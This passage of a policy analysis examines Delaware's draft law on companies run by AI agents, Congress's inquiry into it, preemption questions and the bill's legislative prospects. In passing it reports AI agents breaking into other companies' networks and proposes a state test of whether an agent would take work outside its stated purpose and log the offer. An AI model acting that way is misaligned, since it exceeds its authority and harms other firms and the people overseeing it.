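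Andon Market has few customers, and a clerk can stop most of Luna's mistakes, for example by leaving an electrical cover in place. Harbor Code would have nobody to do this, and its faulty update would reach 40 dental practices before anyone had read it. The shop's small losses are therefore a poor guide to how much a software company or a lender could lose in a night.

The shop's failure to make a profit is also weak evidence about larger firms. Many new shops lose money in their first five months, and Andon Labs did not open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. The cost of the model would matter much less to a business with $10 million in sales. A large firm could also afford engineers to check the agent's work, but more checking would make the firm less like the company Delaware wants to test.

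Andon Labs also has a commercial interest, since in September it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses over to agents. Its unflattering results are more believable because they do not help it sell the product.

### Whether Delaware has assessed the risks

The officials' public statements do not make clear whether Delaware has done its own safety assessment. Patibanda-Sanchez has presented the trial as a way to find out what would happen, which suggests she expected most of the evidence to come from it. The records Comer requested could still include an earlier assessment.

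Andon Labs published the story of the eggs, but the draft exempts companies' reports on such mistakes from the public-records law, so the public might learn less from the trial than from Andon Labs.

The state could answer some of the questions before admitting anyone. It could give an agent a stated purpose in a simulated company, run the company for a simulated year, and then have a customer offer well-paid work outside that purpose. Officials would see whether the agent accepted, whether it recorded the offer in its log, and how long a person took to notice and stop it.

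## Delaware's answer and what Congress can do

Delaware's officials have said little publicly about Comer's letter. Meyer's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter, TechSpot reported on 28 October, and no fuller reply had come to light by 5 December. It is unclear whether Delaware sent any documents by the 9 November deadline.

Meyer may not have refused, because states often send records to a congressional committee in batches after their lawyers have negotiated with its staff, and neither side has to announce it. While his office was reviewing the letter, the Democrats, Meyer's party, won the House in the midterm elections, so he had less to fear from missing the deadline.

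Patibanda-Sanchez, the AI Commission and the leaders of Delaware's legislature do not appear to have responded prominently either. The same appears true of Delaware's two U.S. senators and one U.S. representative, all Democrats, and of the Democrats on Comer's committee.

Some Delaware legislators had discussed federal opposition to state AI policy before the letter arrived. In July, Ed Osienski, the majority whip in the state House, did not expect President Trump's opposition to stop states from making such policy, according to *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (Bouthier, 2026). But he was talking about state AI policy in general.

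### How earlier inquiries involving states ended

Comer has had some success getting governors to testify. In 2025 he asked the governors of Illinois, Minnesota and New York to testify about their states' immigration enforcement policies. All three came that June without a subpoena and spent most of a day defending those policies.

The committee had less success in a dispute over documents. In September 2024, its pandemic subcommittee subpoenaed the office of New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for records about nursing-home deaths under her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. In its final report three months later, the subcommittee complained that Hochul's office had blacked out passages and withheld thousands of documents. The subcommittee closed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the House did not go to court to get the missing material.

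Both inquiries clearly concerned federal matters. Immigration is a federal responsibility, and federal health officials had issued guidance to nursing homes during the pandemic. Delaware's draft bill does not depend on federal money or a federal program, so Comer has to rely mainly on the possibility that Congress will pass a law about companies run by AI.

Comer could avoid some of the difficulty by writing to private parties instead. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Investigates Bloomberg Philanthropies for Partisan Activism with State Attorneys General* (2025) describes an inquiry into a charity's funding of fellows who worked in the offices of state attorneys general. In that inquiry, he sent letters to the charity and to the university center that ran the fellowships.

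Norm Ai probably has its side of any correspondence with the Secretary of State's office. As a private company, it could not argue that a subpoena violated state sovereignty. Zeberkiewicz probably has earlier versions of the bill, though he might claim attorney-client privilege over some of them.

### From a letter to a court order

If Meyer sent nothing, Comer's next step would be a subpoena, which the committee's rules let the chair issue without a vote. Meyer probably could not sue to block it, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over subpoenas they issue as part of their legislative work. To challenge it, he would have to refuse to comply and then defend the refusal if the House tried to punish him.

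The House would do that by holding him in contempt. The committee would vote to recommend it, and then the whole House would vote. After that the House would have three ways to enforce the subpoena:

- It could refer the case to the Justice Department, which would decide whether to prosecute. A conviction carries between one month and a year in jail.
- It could ask a federal judge to order Meyer to hand over the documents. Such lawsuits can take years.
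- It could send its own officer to arrest him. Congress last used this power in 1935.

Most disputes end in a deal well before trial. In January 2026, Comer's committee voted to recommend contempt charges against Bill and Hillary Clinton, who had declined to testify in its inquiry into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Both agreed to testify before the full House voted.

A governor would have a defense that the Clintons did not, because the courts have never settled whether Congress can force a sitting governor to hand over a state's records. In 1953 the House Un-American Activities Committee subpoenaed Governor James Byrnes of South Carolina. He refused to travel to Washington, and the House did not hold him in contempt.

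The courts came closer to the question in the early 1960s. A House committee had subpoenaed the internal records of the Port of New York Authority, which New York and New Jersey ran jointly. The agency's director, Austin Tobin, withheld many of them on the instructions of both governors. A judge convicted him of contempt, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in 1962. It held that the House had not clearly authorized such a broad inquiry, which let it avoid deciding how far Congress could investigate a state agency.

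Meyer could cite *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program. He might argue that if Congress cannot make a sheriff run background checks on gun buyers, it cannot make a governor's staff spend weeks searching for emails about a bill that nobody has introduced. He could add that a committee with this power could harass any state whose ideas it disliked.

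The committee would reply that copying documents is a much smaller burden than running a program. The Court in *Printz* left open whether Congress could require state officials merely to provide information. State officials also have no general right to ignore federal grand jury subpoenas.

The answer may depend on which documents the committee demanded. A subpoena for the state's correspondence with Norm Ai would be fairly narrow and would bear directly on whether AI companies had shaped the bill. A demand for everything about the new entity would include private advice to the governor, and a judge would be more likely to cut it back. When the Supreme Court considered House subpoenas for Trump's financial records in 2020, it told judges to ask whether other sources could supply the information and whether the request was broader than necessary. That case was about a president, but a judge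 might ask the same questions in a case about a governor.

### What happens when the House changes hands

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unenforced subpoenas will lapse with it. On 5 December, Comer had 29 days left, including the Christmas break. That was enough time to issue a subpoena, but probably not to give Meyer a reasonable deadline, hold two contempt votes and persuade a judge to act.

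Democrats will then control both chambers and their subpoena power, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Robert Garcia, the incoming chair, could take over the Delaware inquiry or drop it. If Comer remained on the committee, he could keep writing to Meyer but could no longer issue a subpoena himself.

Garcia's first moves concern matters other than Delaware. In November he warned 13 Trump allies to preserve their records for coming investigations. They include two of Trump's sons and his son-in-law Jared Kushner, Sprunt reports. Later that month Garcia called for a bipartisan inquiry into Trump's role in the chipmaker Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Hendrix and Jackson also quote Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia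 and the Commerce Department.

A Democratic chair might still care about AI companies escaping liability, but Garcia would be investigating a governor of his own party over a bill the state's legislature had not yet considered. A staff-level request for the Norm Ai correspondence seems more likely than a subpoena.

### Whether Congress could override Delaware's law

Congress could do much more to the AIC by legislating than by investigating. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so a federal statute can displace Delaware's if it falls within Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states.

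The trial's limits would not put AICs beyond Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Even if Harbor Code sold only to dental practices in Delaware, it might rent its AI agent from a California developer and store patients' records on a server in Virginia. The Supreme Court also lets Congress regulate local business activity that, in total, has a large effect on interstate commerce. In December 2025 a federal appeals court relied on the commerce power to uphold the law that required companies to disclose their owners.

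The main argument against a federal law is that states have traditionally governed companies. They create nearly all American companies and set most of the rules on who runs them. In 1987 the Supreme Court called a state's authority over the corporations it creates one of the most firmly established principles of company law. Judges therefore usually expect Congress to say so clearly when it overrides that authority.

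Congress can still act despite tradition. It has chartered national banks since the Civil War. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, it passed a law in 2002 that led stock exchanges to require an audit committee of independent directors at nearly every listed company. Delaware had to accept that rule for its corporations.

The wording of a federal law would matter because of *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about sports betting. Congress had forbidden most states to authorize sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The Court struck down that law, holding that Congress could ban sports betting directly but could not order a state legislature to keep it illegal.

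A federal law providing only that "no state may authorize a company managed by an AI agent" would have much the same defect. Congress could avoid the problem by regulating companies and their owners directly. For example, it could require every company in interstate commerce to have a human manager, or make the owners of an AI-run company pay for the harm it causes. The second rule would override the liability shield in § 81-303 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill.

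Such a law would be easy to avoid if Congress drafted it too narrowly. If it applied only to AICs, Joan could close Harbor Code and let the same AI agent run Harbor Software, her ordinary LLC. Even if the law covered every company run by an AI agent, a business could still avoid it by appointing a human manager in name only. Congress would then have to define how much a person must do to count as the manager.

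It would also have to decide which owner must pay. A law that made only the AIC's direct owner liable would leave the same gap as the draft bill when that owner is an LLC with little money. Making the people who own the LLC liable would close the gap, but Joan would then have less protection than the owner of almost any other small business.

### Federal efforts to limit state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI regulations for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision.

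The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026) is the record of a September 2025 hearing on whether the country should have a national AI strategy or "Californication", a joking name for the spread of California's rules to other states. California's AI rules can restrict what a company does elsewhere. Delaware raises a similar problem by being permissive, since its company law could let an AI agent run a business whose customers live in states that never approved the idea.

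Trump then tried to limit state laws by executive order. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, Trump directed the Commerce Secretary to evaluate how recent state AI laws affect interstate commerce and whether they are consistent with the First Amendment. The letter urged the department to look at Colorado's 2024 law, which puts duties on the developers and users of AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, defended the order at a House hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

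An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department can challenge a state law in court, but it needs grounds in a federal statute or the Constitution. Such grounds would be hard to find against the AIC, which adds an option for businesses and does not burden companies from other states.

In February 2026, Republican leaders of the House Science Committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which does studies for Congress, for a "comprehensive review" of federal and state AI laws. Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that the lawmakers wanted the review to inform future legislation. If it covers planned laws as well as existing ones, it could give Congress another way to learn about Delaware's draft.

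States have resisted these efforts. Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, urged members of Congress to stop federal attempts to undermine state laws that protect children and families from harmful uses of AI (Office of Governor Tony Evers, *Gov. Evers Sends Letter to Wisconsin's Congressional Delegation*, 2026). By December 2026, Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

### Whether such a ban would cover the AIC

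The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 would probably not have blocked Delaware's plan. It covered state laws that restricted or otherwise regulated AI systems, but exempted those whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to use. A law that lets an AI agent run a company, and lets regulators waive rules for it, fits that exemption well.

Parts of the draft, such as the activity log and the duty to report adverse events, look more like regulation. If Congress passed a similar ban without the exception, and a court applied it to Delaware's law clause by clause, an AI developer that owned an AIC might argue that the log and the reports were forbidden regulation of AI, while the liability shield was ordinary company law. If the developer won, it would keep the liability shield without some of the duties that came with it.

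A judge could prevent this by striking down the whole Act, on the ground that Delaware's legislators would not have wanted the shield without the safeguards. The drafters could make that outcome more likely by adding a sentence that ends the shield if a court removes the log or the reporting duties.

A ban on state regulation would therefore tend to help the AIC. Congress would have to restrict companies run by AI or make their owners more liable to stop the AIC, which is closer to what many Democrats want from AI law.

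Such a bill would still be unlikely to pass in 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto one that reached him. His administration has mostly tried to remove limits on AI companies, although it might make an exception for a plan from a Democratic state. Members of Congress also have little reason to hurry while Delaware's bill has no sponsor.

### The bill's chances in Delaware

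The draft's heading names the 153rd General Assembly, whose term ended with the November 2026 election, so it will need to be changed before anyone can introduce the draft. The next Assembly convenes on 12 January 2027 and normally ends its yearly session on 30 June. State Representative Cyndie Romer, a member of the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware in June 2026 that legislators would not consider the proposal until the next Assembly convened.

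The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of all members of each chamber, according to its opening words, because Delaware's constitution sets that threshold for new taxes and the bill would charge each AIC $1,000 a year. Changes to the state's corporation law need a two-thirds vote, but an AIC resembles an LLC more than a corporation, and legislators have not treated LLC bills as corporation law.

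| Type of bill | Votes needed in the House (41 members) | Votes needed in the Senate (21 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 21 | 11 |
| Bill with a new tax, such as the AIC draft | 25 | 13 |
| Change to corporation law | 28 | 14 |

In the outgoing General Assembly, Democrats held 27 seats in the House and 15 in the Senate. They could pass the bill without Republican votes if no more than two Democrats in each chamber opposed it. If a court decided that the AIC Act was really a corporation law, Democrats would have needed at least one Republican vote in the House.

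The unanimous votes for the 2025 resolution are weak evidence of how the legislature would vote on the bill. Legislators would have to decide on a new kind of company with a liability shield, after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other companies' networks. Republicans who supported the resolution might also hesitate to back a plan that a senior member of their party in Congress has attacked.

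Sponsors could make passage easier by removing the tax, which might lower the requirement to a simple majority. However, the constitution's rule also covers license fees, and opponents could argue that the application fee counts as a license fee. The state would lose little income by removing the tax during a small trial.

Delaware's legislators may have a better chance than Congress of getting the records Comer requested. Patibanda-Sanchez needs their votes, so they don't have to settle whether a governor can ignore a subpoena. If the bill keeps the tax, 17 representatives or 9 senators could block it until she publishes the state's agreements with Norm Ai, the names of her study group's members and any safety assessment her office has made.
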